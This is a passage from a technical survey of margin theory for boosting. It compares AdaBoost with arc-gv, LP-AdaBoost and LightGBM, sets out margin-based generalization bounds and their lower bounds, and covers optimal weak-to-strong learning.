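These failures barely weaken the 1998 theory, which depends on the whole margin distribution and does not require the largest possible minimum margin. Breiman's arc-gv aims more directly to maximize the minimum margin, but it differs from AdaBoost by only one line of pseudocode, according to Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies (2006).

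### Margins in the 1998 experiments

Schapire and colleagues plotted margin distributions for the letter data after 5, 100 and 1,000 rounds of boosting with C4.5 trees. The share of examples with margins below 0.5 fell from 7.7% to zero between rounds 5 and 100.

Boosting raised the small margins partly by lowering the large ones. After 1,000 rounds of boosting, even the largest margins were well below 1. With 1,000 bagged trees, as many as half of the examples had a margin of 1, meaning that every tree chose the correct label, but many more examples than with boosting had margins near zero. The same contrast appeared on two other datasets, "satimage" with 6 classes and "vehicle" with 4, although each graph came from a single run. Both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly on all three datasets, so the difference could hardly have been seen in their training errors.

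The difference arises because bagging grows each tree without regard to the others' mistakes. If each tree has a 55% chance of getting a two-class example right, the example's margin will settle near 0.1 as more trees vote. AdaBoost gives that example more weight, so later trees are more likely to get it right.

An artificial problem from the same paper shows how much this can matter. Each case has seven features, and each feature independently equals the label with probability 0.9. The base learner picks the single feature that best predicts the label on its training data. An equal vote of all seven would be wrong on about 0.3% of new cases. With 500 training examples, bagging had a test error of 5.6% after 200 rounds, while boosting reached 0.6%. By chance, some features match the labels slightly better than others in any training set, and bagging keeps choosing them. AdaBoost cannot choose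 the same feature twice in a row, because after each update the feature just used is right on examples carrying exactly half the weight.

Boosted stumps had much smaller margins than boosted trees. A stump has only two outcomes, so a single stump cannot distinguish 26 letters. Schapire and colleagues therefore used a version of boosting in which each base classifier gives a set of plausible labels, and the combined classifier picks the label that appears in these sets most often. Boosting reduced the training error far below that of a single stump but could not produce large margins.

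They attributed this to the stumps' higher weighted errors, in line with Theorem 5. In the two-class case, the theorem guarantees margins above 0.5 only if the weighted errors stay below about 8%. Full trees may have errors that low on heavily reweighted data, but stumps rarely do. With weighted errors of 40%, the theorem guarantees margins only up to about 0.1. Schapire and colleagues presumed that such small margins did not hurt the stumps' predictions, because stumps are so much simpler than full trees.

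## Do larger margins go with lower test error?

If boosting predicts well because it produces large margins, an algorithm that produces larger ones should predict better, as long as nothing else changes. Breiman built such an algorithm in 1999 and found that it usually predicted worse. The dispute that followed was largely about whether his algorithm had also changed something else.

### Breiman's arc-gv

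Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, designed arc-gv to maximise the minimum margin. It differs from AdaBoost only in its vote weights:

αₜ = ½ ln((1 − εₜ)/εₜ) − ½ ln((1 + ρₜ)/(1 − ρₜ))

The first part is AdaBoost's weight. In the second part, ρₜ is the minimum margin of the vote so far. AdaBoost gives a classifier with a weighted error of 30% a weight of 0.42. Arc-gv gives it a weight of 0.22 if the current minimum margin is 0.2, and zero if the margin is 0.4. A classifier gets a positive weight only if twice its edge exceeds the current minimum margin. By von Neumann's theorem, the base class contains such a classifier as long as some vote has a larger minimum margin than the current one.

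Breiman also proved a bound on test error that depends on the minimum margin. For a vote whose minimum margin θ₀ is positive and not too small, the bound is of order ln m · ln|H| / (mθ₀²). The complexity term in the 1998 theorem is the square root of this, so where that term is 0.1, Breiman's bound is around 0.01, ignoring constants. If the 1998 bound was a reason to think that the margin distribution matters, Breiman's was a stronger reason to think that the minimum margin does.

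In Breiman's experiments, larger margins went with higher test error. He ran arc-gv and AdaBoost for 100 rounds with CART trees, all pruned to the same number of leaves to keep their complexity equal. The most striking results came from trees with 16 leaves, where arc-gv's margins were higher than AdaBoost's across the whole distribution, not just at the bottom, but its test error was also higher on almost every data set. Breiman concluded that Schapire and colleagues' explanation "is not complete".

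### Deeper trees

Reyzin and Schapire (2006) revisited these experiments in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*. They again used 16-leaf trees but ran 500 rounds, because they saw no clear difference in margins after 100. Two of their five data sets consist of handwritten digits, 1s and 7s in ocr17 and 4s and 9s in ocr49. The table gives averages over ten random splits, with AdaBoost's figure first in each pair.

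| Data set | Test error, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Minimum margin | Tree depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% / 3.04% | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46% / 7.69% | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| ocr17 | 0.96% / 1.76% | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| ocr49 | 2.04% / 2.38% | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 3.18% / 3.45% | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin and the higher test error on all five datasets. The breast cancer result is weak evidence by itself, because each test set had only 69 cases and arc-gv made about 21 mistakes against 17 over all ten splits. The digit and splice test sets had thousands of cases.

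Reyzin and Schapire explain arc-gv's higher test error by the depth of its trees, shown in the last column. Trees with the same number of leaves can differ greatly in depth. A balanced 16-leaf tree has four questions on every path, while the most lopsided one has 15 on its longest. Arc-gv grew deeper trees on every data set, and a label that depends on a longer chain of questions is more likely to reflect an accident of the training data. The gap between the test and training errors of individual trees was also larger for arc-gv on every data set, for example 4.1 percentage points against 3.7 on ocr49. The 1998 bounds depend on the complexity of the base classifiers as well as on the margins, so a higher error with more complex trees does not contradict them.

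This shows that Breiman did not hold everything fixed in his comparison, but not that depth caused the higher error. On ocr17, the depths were almost identical and the gaps were 2.0 and 1.9 points, yet arc-gv's error was nearly twice AdaBoost's.

The extra depth also barely changes the bound. There are about 1.5 million shapes of 16-leaf tree with depth at most 7 and about 3.4 million with depth at most 8, so the extra level adds 0.8 to ln|H|. Choosing one of an image's 196 pixels for each of the tree's 15 tests contributes about 79. On ocr49, the deeper trees would raise ln|H|/θ² by around 1%, while arc-gv's larger minimum margin would lower it by about 15%. Depth may be a sign of overfitting that the count of possible trees doesn't reflect, but the support for that comes from the measured gaps rather than the theorem.

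### The same comparison with stumps

Stumps avoid this problem because they all have the same shape. Reyzin and Schapire ran both algorithms with stumps for 100 rounds and averaged the results over 100 trials.

| Data set | Test error, AdaBoost / arc-gv | Minimum margin | Average margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 4.29% / 4.15% | −0.06 / −0.01 | 0.27 / 0.07 |
| Ionosphere | 9.58% / 10.27% | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.20 / 0.09 |
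| ocr17 | 1.10% / 1.12% | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.36 / 0.14 |
| ocr49 | 6.28% / 6.38% | −0.07 / −0.02 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
| Splice | 6.79% / 7.22% | −0.07 / −0.01 | 0.21 / 0.06 |

Arc-gv had the larger minimum margin on three of the five data sets, but AdaBoost's average margin was two to four times as large on all five. Because arc-gv could not grow deeper trees, it raised the lowest margins by lowering the others.

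The 1998 theorem allows for this trade-off. Suppose vote A gives each of 1,000 training examples a margin of 0.05, while vote B gives one example a margin of 0.01 and the other 999 a margin of 0.30. Vote A has the larger minimum margin, but for vote B we can set θ just below 0.30. The one example with a smaller margin then adds 0.001 to the bound, and the complexity term is about a sixth of vote A's.

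The stump results support the theory only weakly. AdaBoost had lower test error on four data sets, by between 0.02 and 0.69 percentage points, and arc-gv had lower test error on breast cancer. The errors were nearly equal even though the margins differed by a factor of two to four. Reyzin and Schapire also report that if boosting runs for longer, the two algorithms' margin distributions and test errors begin to converge.

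### Keeping the classifiers and changing the weights

Grove and Schuurmans had already found a cleaner way to isolate the minimum margin in 1998. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011), in *A Refined Margin Analysis for Boosting Algorithms via Equilibrium Margin*, describe their method, LP-AdaBoost. It runs AdaBoost, keeps the base classifiers and throws away their vote weights. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, then finds the non-negative weights b₁, …, b_T, summing to one, that make μ as large as possible subject to

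yᵢ(b₁h₁(xᵢ) + … + b_T h_T(xᵢ)) ≥ μ for every training example i.

LP-AdaBoost reweights AdaBoost's classifiers to get the largest minimum margin they allow. Both methods use the same classifiers, so tree depth cannot explain a difference in their test error. Grove and Schuurmans found that LP-AdaBoost always had the larger minimum margin but had higher test error on most data sets.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 17 data sets, once with stumps and once with balanced eight-leaf trees. LP-AdaBoost had the larger minimum margin in all 34 comparisons. Its average test error was higher in 26, lower in one, and the same to a tenth of a percentage point in seven. With trees on the "magic04" data set, it raised the minimum margin from −0.21 to −0.09, and the test error rose from 15.6% to 22.5%.

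This is much stronger evidence than the arc-gv experiments provide that a larger minimum margin does not by itself improve predictions. The whole distribution of margins may still matter, because raising the smallest margins can lower many others.

### Bounds that use more of the distribution

Breiman's theoretical argument still needed an answer, since his bound for the minimum margin was sharper than the 1998 bound for the whole distribution. Wang and colleagues answered it with a bound that allows some examples to have small margins. For any share q of the training set, let θ(q) be the largest threshold for which at most a share q of the examples have smaller margins. Then, with high probability,

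error on new cases ≤ ln|H|/m + the smallest value, over all q, of D⁻¹(q, u)

The quantity u shrinks as θ(q) grows, and its main term is 8 ln(2|H|) · ln(2m²/ln|H|) / (m·θ(q)²). D⁻¹(q, u) is the rate p, no smaller than q, at which the relative entropy q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) equals u. It is an upper limit on the true rate when the observed rate is q. If u is 0.01, the limit is about one percentage point above an observed rate of zero, but about six points above an observed rate of 20%.

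The equilibrium margin is the threshold θ(q) at the best choice of q. If the best q is zero, the equilibrium margin is the minimum margin. Breiman's bound corresponds roughly to always choosing q = 0, and Wang and colleagues proved that their bound is lower than Breiman's wherever his applies.

They also proved a rule for comparing two votes. If one has an equilibrium margin at least as large as the other's, and no larger a share of examples below it, its bound is no higher. They tested whether its test error was lower too, using AdaBoost and LP-AdaBoost:

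| Base classifiers | Data sets | Results that agreed with the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stumps | 12 larger | 11 |
| Stumps | 5 smaller | 4 |
| Eight-leaf trees | 12 larger | 8 |
| Eight-leaf trees | 5 smaller | 1 |

The rule made no prediction in four of the larger-data comparisons, because neither vote was at least as good as the other on both the equilibrium margin and the number of examples below it. In the one comparison where LP-AdaBoost had the lower test error, it also had the larger equilibrium margin and fewer examples below it, which is consistent with the rule. The rule was of little use on the smaller data sets with trees. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the bound being loose, especially with only a few hundred examples.

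The bound is also loose when q is large. For boosted trees on the letter data, with the alphabet split into two halves, the equilibrium margin was 0.25, and 71% of the training examples had smaller margins. The bound is never lower than q, so it was above 71%, while the test error was 7.7%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound exceeds one half on most data sets and suggest using it only to compare votes. Even that comparison depends on a margin that most training examples fail to reach, although the vote classifies the great majority of new cases correctly.

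Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, brought these bounds together. Their "kth margin bound" uses the kth smallest margin in the training set. Setting k = 1 gives a result much like Breiman's, and choosing the best k gives one much like the equilibrium margin bound. They then proved a bound from the same ingredients as the 1998 theorem. If s is the share of training examples with margins below θ, then with high probability

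error on new cases ≤ 2/m + the smallest value, over all θ, of s + (7μ + 3√(3μ))/(3m) + √(3μs/m)

where μ = (8/θ²) · ln m · ln(2|H|) + ln(2|H|/δ).

When s is zero, the last term vanishes and the rest shrinks almost as fast as 1/m, like Breiman's bound. As s grows, the square root dominates, as in the 1998 bound. The improvement comes from an inequality that accounts for how much the training examples vary, which the inequality in the 1998 proof did not. If only 1% of the examples have margins below θ, a random sample gives a more precise estimate of that share than it would of a share near one half.

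Gao and Zhou offered the kth margin bound as a defence against Breiman. It is sharper than his bound, so sharpness is no longer a reason to prefer the minimum margin to the whole distribution of margins. *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019) later showed that, for some sources of data, the kth margin bound cannot be improved much. But neither result explains why arc-gv made more mistakes even though its margins were higher throughout. To explain that, the defence still depends on arc-gv's trees having been more complex.

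### Gradient boosting

Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020), in *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, found a case that neither tree depth nor the whole margin distribution can explain. They studied gradient boosters, which include the best-performing boosting programs. These typically use regression trees, which output real numbers rather than votes of −1 or +1, so a tree can change the prediction a lot for some examples and very little for others.

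To calculate margins for such trees, they divided each tree's outputs by its largest absolute output and multiplied its vote weight by the same number, which leaves the prediction unchanged. They then scaled the weights to sum to one, as usual.

They compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a popular gradient booster, using trees of the same size and 200 rounds. They trained on half of each data set and tested on the other half. AdaBoost's figure is again listed first.

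| Data set | Test error, AdaBoost / LightGBM | Mean margin | Mean tree depth | Spread of tree outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forest Cover | 3.31% / 2.91% | 0.170 / 0.028 | 12.4 / 13.9 | 0.969 / 0.025 |
| Boone | 5.89% / 5.52% | 0.311 / 0.082 | 10.2 / 10.4 | 0.917 / 0.056 |
| Higgs | 27.7% / 25.1% | 0.075 / 0.018 | 13.5 / 14.7 | 0.990 / 0.029 |
| Diabetes | 26.8% / 26.0% | 0.148 / 0.142 | 2.63 / 2.63 | 0.973 / 0.214 |

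LightGBM had smaller mean margins than AdaBoost on all four data sets and deeper trees on three, yet its test error was lower on all four. On Forest Cover, AdaBoost's margins were larger throughout the positive part of the distribution, so no positive θ gives LightGBM the smaller bound. The reply to Breiman was that the vote with larger margins had deeper trees. That reply does not apply here, because the vote with smaller margins had the deeper trees.

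The results were similar on the three large data sets when both algorithms used stumps, which all have the same depth. On Boone, for instance, LightGBM had a mean margin of 0.042 and a test error of 7.4%, compared with 0.138 and 8.2% for AdaBoost. On Diabetes, LightGBM had both the larger mean margin and the lower error.

The cause is how LightGBM's trees distribute their outputs. On Forest Cover, most scaled outputs were close to zero, and only about one in 5,000 had an absolute value above 0.95. Grønlund and colleagues give the example of a point that the first tree classifies correctly with an output of 1. If every later tree has the same vote weight but outputs 0 on this point, its margin after t rounds is 1/t. After 200 rounds the margin has fallen from 1 to 0.005, although no tree has voted against the label. In a vote of ±1 classifiers, by contrast, a margin of 0.005 means that almost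 half the weight is for the wrong label.

Their refined bound distinguishes these two cases. On each training example it measures the average squared difference between a tree's output and the output of the whole vote. For ±1 classifiers this is 1 minus the squared margin, which is close to 1 when the margin is small. For trees that mostly output zero, it can be tiny. A weighted kind of average that emphasises the examples with the largest differences then combines these values into one number, V, the spread in the table's last column. The bound has the form of the kth margin bound, but with 1/θ² replaced by

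N = the larger of V/θ² and 1/θ

The polling proof explains this, because a random poll has to be large if the polled classifiers disagree strongly but can be smaller if their outputs are all close to the average. Suppose 100 trees have equal weight and, on every training example, exactly one outputs the correct label while the rest output zero. Each margin is 0.01, so 1/θ² is 10,000. The spread is slightly below 0.01, which reduces N to 100.

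On the real Forest Cover data, the correction roughly offsets LightGBM's smaller margins. At the mean margins, 1/θ² is about 37 times as large for LightGBM as for AdaBoost, but LightGBM's spread is about 1/39 as large. When Grønlund and colleagues plotted N across the whole margin distribution, the ordering of the two methods matched their test errors much better than before.

They do not treat this as final proof that small outputs explain the success of gradient boosting. They devised the measure after seeing where the ordinary margin failed, and they tested it on only four data sets. LightGBM also differs from AdaBoost in how it trains its trees and how far it moves the vote each round. Still, the stump results are hard to reconcile with the simpler claim that larger margins go with lower error whenever the base classifiers are equally complex.

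### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would change the margins and nothing else that affects the bound. The two voting classifiers would need the same training examples and equally complex base classifiers. Trees with the same number of leaves can still differ in complexity. If the trees have real-valued outputs, those outputs would also need the same spread. Researchers would need to choose their measure of the margin distribution in advance, because the minimum, average or equilibrium margin will often fit the result afterwards.

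Wang and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require choosing a measure of margins. They would start from AdaBoost's vote and use linear programming to reweight the same classifiers, raising the total margin as much as possible without lowering any example's margin. The new vote would be at least as good by any sensible measure of margins, so the theory implies that it should usually make fewer mistakes. But they found that usually no reweighting can raise the total without lowering some example's margin.

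Reyzin and Schapire had a similar problem. They looked for base classifiers of constant complexity that would let arc-gv achieve higher margins overall, but AdaBoost had the higher average margin in every case they tried. Even if someone found better weights, the result might not show whether larger margins themselves lower test error, because the new weights could also change how evenly the vote averages its trees. Wyner and colleagues attribute boosting's success to that averaging rather than to the margins.

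## How tight can margin bounds be made?

The 1998 bound gives no guarantee on the letter data, and later bounds are still loose on most real data sets. Theorists have kept tightening these bounds, and since 2019 they have also proved limits on how tight they can be.

Most of the bounds depend on one ratio, r. For a finite base class H, r = ln|H| / (θ²m), and for an infinite class with VC dimension d, r = d / (θ²m). The ratio is small when there are many examples, the margins are large and the base classifiers are simple. In the table, s is the share of training examples with margins at most θ, and L is ln(1/r). The table includes a 2002 bound by Koltchinskii and Panchenko, as quoted by Grønlund and colleagues, and one from *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers* (Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2025). The table omits constants and the terms for the failure probability δ.

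| Result | Assumptions | Bound on the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schapire and colleagues, 1998 | finite class | s + √(r ln m) |
| Breiman, 1999 | finite class, all margins at least θ | r ln m |
| Koltchinskii and Panchenko, 2002 | finite class | s + √r |
| Gao and Zhou, published 2013 | finite class | s + r ln m + √(s · r ln m) |
| Gao and Zhou, published 2013 | VC dimension d | the same, with ln m · ln(m/d) in place of ln m |
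| Høgsgaard and Larsen, February 2025 | VC dimension d | s + rL(ln L)² + √(s · rL(ln L)²) |
| Larsen and Schalburg, November 2025 | finite class | s + rL + √(s · r ln(e/s)) |
| Høgsgaard, July 2026 | VC dimension d, all margins above θ | rL |
| Høgsgaard, July 2026, for AdaBoost | VC dimension d, **edge of at least γ on every reweighting** | rL, with θ = γ |

Only the last row assumes an edge. The others hold for any vote with the stated margins.

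Suppose there are 100,000 examples and a million base classifiers, and 5% of the examples have margins of at most 1/4. Then r is about 0.0022. Ignoring constants, the 1998 bound adds 16 percentage points to the 5%, the 2002 bound adds 4.7, the 2013 bound adds 6.1 and the November 2025 bound adds 3.5.

A bound that shrinks faster as the sample grows is eventually tighter, but its constants can make it looser on smaller samples. If all the margins are above 1/4, the 2013 theorem with its actual constants gives a bound of about 50% for 100,000 examples, while the 1998 bound is about 23%. With a million examples, the 2013 bound is 6% and the 1998 bound is 8%.

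### Votes that err as much as the bound allows

An upper bound on error must hold for every vote with the stated margins. To show that the bound can't be improved, it is enough to find one data distribution and one vote with those margins whose error is as large as the bound. *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* was the first paper to do this. Its argument for the case where all margins are at least θ is as follows.

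1. *Leave some points unseen.* Give every case the label +1, and draw the m training examples from a set of equally likely points whose number is a small multiple of m/ln m. With a million draws from 145,000 points, each point appears about seven times on average, but about 145 points never appear.
2. *Build a small but flexible base class.* Take randomly generated classifiers, plus the one that always outputs +1. The paper runs a variant of AdaBoost on such a class to show that its votes can very probably match any given labelling with at most about ln|H|/θ² negative points, with a margin of at least θ everywhere.
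3. *Pick the bad vote.* Choose the labelling that is +1 on every point in the training set and −1 on about ln|H|/θ² of the unseen ones. The matching vote has a margin of at least θ on every training example but is wrong on all those unseen points.
4. *Add up its errors.* Each point has a probability of about (ln m)/m, so the vote's error is about ln|H| · ln m / (θ²m), or r ln m. This is Breiman's rate.

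To cover votes with some small margins, the proof adds points whose labels are nearly random. If a point has label +1 with probability 0.55, it takes on the order of 100 observations to tell which label is more likely. With too few, a classifier will often pick the less likely label. These points add about √(s · r) to the error.

The same paper proves a second lower bound on error, this time for learning algorithms rather than individual votes. For any algorithm, there is a source of data on which some vote has the stated margins but the algorithm's output has error of at least about s + r + √(s · r). This bound has no factor of ln m, so it left open whether a good algorithm could avoid the worst votes.

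### What tightness means

A margin bound is tight if no bound that uses the same quantities can be smaller, apart from constants, and still hold for every vote and every source of data. This describes the worst case, so a tight bound may still predict the error on a given data set poorly.

The data in the lower-bound proof, where every label is +1, illustrate the difference. If we add the classifier that always outputs −1 to the base class, we can give it a weight of (1 − θ)/2 and give the classifier that always outputs +1 the remaining (1 + θ)/2. This vote never errs, and its margin is exactly θ on every example. The bad vote also has margins of at least θ on all its training examples, so a bound evaluated at θ is the same for both. That bound is accurate for the bad vote but far too high for the vote that never errs.

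On the Forest Cover dataset, the bounds that wrongly ranked AdaBoost above LightGBM were already nearly tight. Grønlund and colleagues point out that the lower-bound proofs use only base classifiers that output −1 or +1. The proofs therefore do not rule out better bounds that also depend on the size of the outputs, as Grønlund and colleagues' refined bound does.

### Closing the gap for finite base classes

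Grønlund and colleagues also sharpened the 2019 limit by putting a factor of ln(1/s) under the square root, and conjectured that the result was tight. In November 2025, Larsen and Schalburg proved a matching upper bound for finite base classes. Their bound is the first to be tight simultaneously in the size of the base class, the margin, the share of small margins, the number of examples and the failure probability.

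Their proof starts from the 1998 comparison between a vote and a random poll of its members. A poll can show a large margin where the full vote has a small one, or the reverse. Each kind of disagreement can occur on new cases and on training examples, which gives two terms that raise the bound and two that lower it. The 1998 proof drops the two that lower it and makes the other two negligible by using polls of about (ln m)/θ² members.

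Larsen and Schalburg keep all four. New cases and training examples come from the same source, so disagreements on one set largely offset those on the other. The square-root term in their bound matches what polls of about ln(e/s)/θ² members would give. In the example with 100,000 training examples and s = 5%, that is 64 members instead of 184.

The practical gain is modest. In that example the square-root term shrinks by a factor of about 1.7, and the authors accept that the gap they closed is arguably small. Their result is tight except possibly when the training set is enormous compared with the base class, a case the lower bound does not cover.

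### Infinite base classes

For infinite base classes, the older bounds had two logarithmic factors. Høgsgaard and Larsen nearly removed one of them. They first cut off the values of all votes at −θ and θ, because a vote's exact value does not matter beyond that range. They then replaced the infinite set of votes with a finite list that approximates every cut-off vote to within θ/2 on the data. The cutoff makes the list short enough to give the February 2025 bound.

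In July 2026, Høgsgaard removed the remaining excess for votes whose margins are all above θ, using a proof idea that came from exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5. The proof bounds the chance of drawing a training set on which some vote has all its margins above θ but errs on a share ε of new cases.

1. Draw k = εm/2 further examples. The misleading vote is wrong on all of them with probability at least ε^k.
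2. Pool the m + k examples. Call a group of k examples dangerous if some vote is wrong on the whole group but has margins above θ on all the rest. The collection of dangerous groups has VC dimension at most D, a constant times d/θ². This holds because a vote cannot match random labels better than its best member does, and the members come from a class of VC dimension d. There are therefore at most (e(m + k)/D)^D dangerous groups.
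3. Every group of k in the pool is equally likely to be the extra draw, and there are at least ((m + k)/k)^k groups in total. Dividing the number of dangerous groups by this total bounds the chance that the extra draw is dangerous.
4. Combining these steps, the chance of a misleading training set is at most (e(m + k)/D)^D · 2^(−k). This becomes tiny once k is a few times D ln(m/D), which corresponds to an ε of about rL.

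With a million training examples, a VC dimension of 10 and all margins above 0.1, the ratio r is 0.001. If constants are ignored, the 2013 bound on the test error is then 16%, the February 2025 bound is 2.6%, and the July 2026 bound is 0.7%. For voting classifiers with some small margins, the best possible bound for infinite classes of base classifiers is still unknown.

### AdaBoost is not an optimal learner

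If the base learner finds an edge of at least γ on every reweighting of the training set, AdaBoost gives every example a margin above γ/2 after (ln m)/γ² rounds. Høgsgaard combined this known fact with the new margin bound. AdaBoost's error is then at most a constant times

d ln(mγ²/d) / (mγ²) + ln(1/δ)/m.

A lower bound from 2023 matches this upper bound over a wide range of sample sizes, so AdaBoost's worst-case error is now known up to constants.

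Other methods can do better than AdaBoost under the same assumption. *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (Larsen and Ritzert, 2022) showed that the best achievable error is of order d/(mγ²) + ln(1/δ)/m, without the logarithmic factor in AdaBoost's rate. No learner can beat this in general, even one given the distribution of cases and the set of possible labellings. With a million examples, d = 10 and γ = 0.1, AdaBoost's worst-case rate is about seven times the optimal one, ignoring constants.

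The 2023 lower bound comes from *AdaBoost is not an Optimal Weak to Strong Learner* (Høgsgaard, Larsen and Ritzert, 2023). Every case again has label +1, and the training set misses some points, this time about d/γ² of them. AdaBoost gives every training example some weight in every round, so the base learner can compute which points are missing. The proof constructs a base learner that uses this information. Whenever AdaBoost concentrates its weights on few examples, this learner returns a classifier that has edge γ on the weighted training data but is wrong slightly more than half the time on a chosen set of missing points.

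If the weights are spread over many examples, the base learner instead returns a classifier that outputs +1 almost everywhere but is wrong on about d/γ² points. If AdaBoost gives this classifier a large vote weight, the final vote is wrong on those points. If the vote weight is small, the final vote is wrong on the missing points. Høgsgaard and colleagues show that the same argument covers several variants of AdaBoost designed to produce larger margins, since these variants also train every base classifier on the full training set.

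So AdaBoost is not optimal, because some combination of data and base learner makes it need more examples than necessary. For a target error of 1%, it needs more by a factor of ln(100), or about 4.6, up to constants. But the theorem does not show that AdaBoost needs extra data in ordinary use, because a program such as CART does not search for classifiers that fail on unseen points.

### A majority of three votes

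All the optimal methods that Høgsgaard and Larsen describe train several boosted classifiers on different parts or samples of the data, then take a majority vote among them. For m training examples, Larsen and Ritzert's original method needs about m^0.79 runs of boosting, or 57,000 for a million examples. Later work reduced the number of runs to one that grows like ln m, using bootstrap samples, and then to five, using separate parts of the training set. The February 2025 paper reduced it to three.

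Suppose a vote trained on one random part is wrong on a case x with probability p. The parts are independent, so the chance that at least two of the three votes are wrong on x is at most 3p², or 0.03 when p is 0.1. But if p is close to 1, taking the majority does not help, so the proof has to show that such cases are rare.

To do this, Høgsgaard and Larsen group the cases by p and apply their margin bound within each group. AdaBoost has large margins on all its training examples, so its error must be low on any group that supplies many of them. A group with high p must therefore be small. Its probability is at most about d/(mγ²p), times a logarithmic factor. Multiplying this by p² gives the group's contribution, which shrinks as p does, so the total over all groups is of order d/(mγ²). With a single vote, the factor would be p rather than p², so the contributions would not shrink and the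 logarithm would remain.

None of the three needs larger margins than AdaBoost already guarantees, so the improvement over AdaBoost comes from combining independent votes. This guarantee covers the average error over training sets, whereas Larsen and Ritzert's holds with high probability for a single training set. *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2024) notes that the number of examples needed is not the only measure of a boosting method, and argues for also comparing the optimal methods in experiments.

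### Weighting complexity by share of the vote

A tight bound can still improve if it takes in more information about the vote. The bounds in the table charge a vote for the richness of the whole base class. If the class includes deep trees, a vote that gives them 1% of its weight pays as much as one that uses nothing else. Cortes, Mohri and Syed (2014), in *Deep Boosting*, proved a bound without this defect. They divide the base class into families H₁, …, H_p of increasing complexity, such as trees of depth 1, 2, 3 and so on. With high probability,

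error on new cases ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most θ) + (4/θ) · Σ aₜR(hₜ) + a term of order √[(ln p / (θ²m)) · ln(θ²m / ln p)]

Here aₜ is the scaled weight of base classifier hₜ, and R(hₜ) is the Rademacher complexity of its family, which measures how closely the best classifier in the family can match random labels on m points, averaged over many labellings. The bound does not assume that the base classifiers have an edge over random guessing.

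With 10,000 examples and 10 features, the paper's formulas give a complexity of at most about 0.05 for stumps and 0.45 for trees with 15 nodes. A vote with 90% of its weight on stumps and 10% on the larger trees has an average complexity of about 0.09, whereas a bound for the whole class would use 0.45. The guarantee is still weak because the bound multiplies this average by 4/θ, which gives 0.72 at θ = 1/2.

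The bound nevertheless led to a useful algorithm. DeepBoost minimises the exponential loss plus a penalty on each tree's vote weight, with a higher penalty for trees from more complex families. Without the penalty, it is AdaBoost. Cortes and colleagues compared the two on eight data sets, using trees and choosing the settings on separate validation data. DeepBoost had the lower average test error on all eight, but the difference was statistically significant only on the two largest, both of handwritten digits. DeepBoost's error was 0.41% against AdaBoost's 0.47% for telling 1s from 7s, and 1.82% against 1.98% for telling 4s from 9s.

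DeepBoost has more settings to tune than AdaBoost, which could account for some of its advantage. However, a version of AdaBoost with a uniform penalty on all vote weights had error rates of 0.47% and 1.97% on the digits, almost the same as AdaBoost. This suggests that the gain came from penalizing complex trees more heavily. The penalty did not always lead to smaller trees. On the "german" data set, DeepBoost's trees averaged 16 nodes, while AdaBoost did best on the validation data with 3-node trees.

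## What does it mean that noisy data have no margin?

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra argue that margin theory does little to explain classifiers that reproduce wrong labels, because "no margin is present in the data". This cannot be literally true of the training set, because a vote that fits every label has, by definition, a positive margin on every training example, including the mislabelled ones.

The claim that noisy data have no margin is true of new cases. Suppose a case has label +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. If the vote on it is 0.5, the margin is 0.5 when the label is +1 and −0.5 when it is −1. No vote has a positive margin for both labels, so if noise can affect any case, no vote separates the two classes. But the 1998 theorems do not assume that the classes can be separated. They hold for any source of data and use only the margins of the training examples. An objection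 therefore has to show that noise worsens either those margins or the complexity term.

One of the two papers cited for the claim, by Belkin, Ma and Mandal, outlines such an objection in one sentence. They write that, with noisy labels, the number of examples margin theory needs for a good guarantee must grow in proportion to the number available. If so, more data never produce a good guarantee. The bounds depend mainly on the ratio ln|H| / (θ²m), so this can happen if the margins shrink as examples accumulate or if the base classifiers become more complex.

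### Simple base classifiers lose their margins

Suppose each example has the wrong label with probability η < 1/2, regardless of its description. Then the Bayes error on new noisy examples is η.

As noted earlier, if all the training margins of a vote are above θ, the complexity term alone must be at least as large as the Bayes error. With the approximation given by Schapire and colleagues, this means that

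√(2 ln m · ln|H| / (mθ²)) ≥ η, and so θ ≤ (1/η) · √(2 ln m · ln|H| / m).

The table gives this limit on θ for a million base classifiers.

| Training examples | η = 5% | η = 20% | η = 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | no limit | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | no limit | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The 0.80 figure is rough because the approximation is good only for θ up to 1/2. The full inequality from the 1998 proof gives a limit of about 0.9.

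With clean labels, the margins can stay large as the number of examples m grows, and when they do, the complexity term tends to zero. With noisy labels, the minimum margin of a vote that fits every example falls roughly as 1/√m. This cancels the benefit of the extra examples, and the complexity term never drops below η.

### Why the edge vanishes

Von Neumann's theorem gives a sharper limit and also shows why the margins shrink. For any weighting of the examples, no vote can have a minimum margin larger than twice the best edge of a base classifier under that weighting. So we can choose a weighting that makes edges hard to find. We put half the total weight on the mislabelled examples and half on the correctly labelled ones, spread evenly within each group.

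For a base classifier, let A be the share of correctly labelled examples on which it agrees with the Bayes classifier, and let B be that share among the mislabelled examples. The base classifier matches the given label of a correctly labelled example when it agrees with the Bayes classifier, and that of a mislabelled example when it disagrees. Since each group has half the total weight, its weighted accuracy is A/2 + (1 − B)/2, and twice its edge is A − B.

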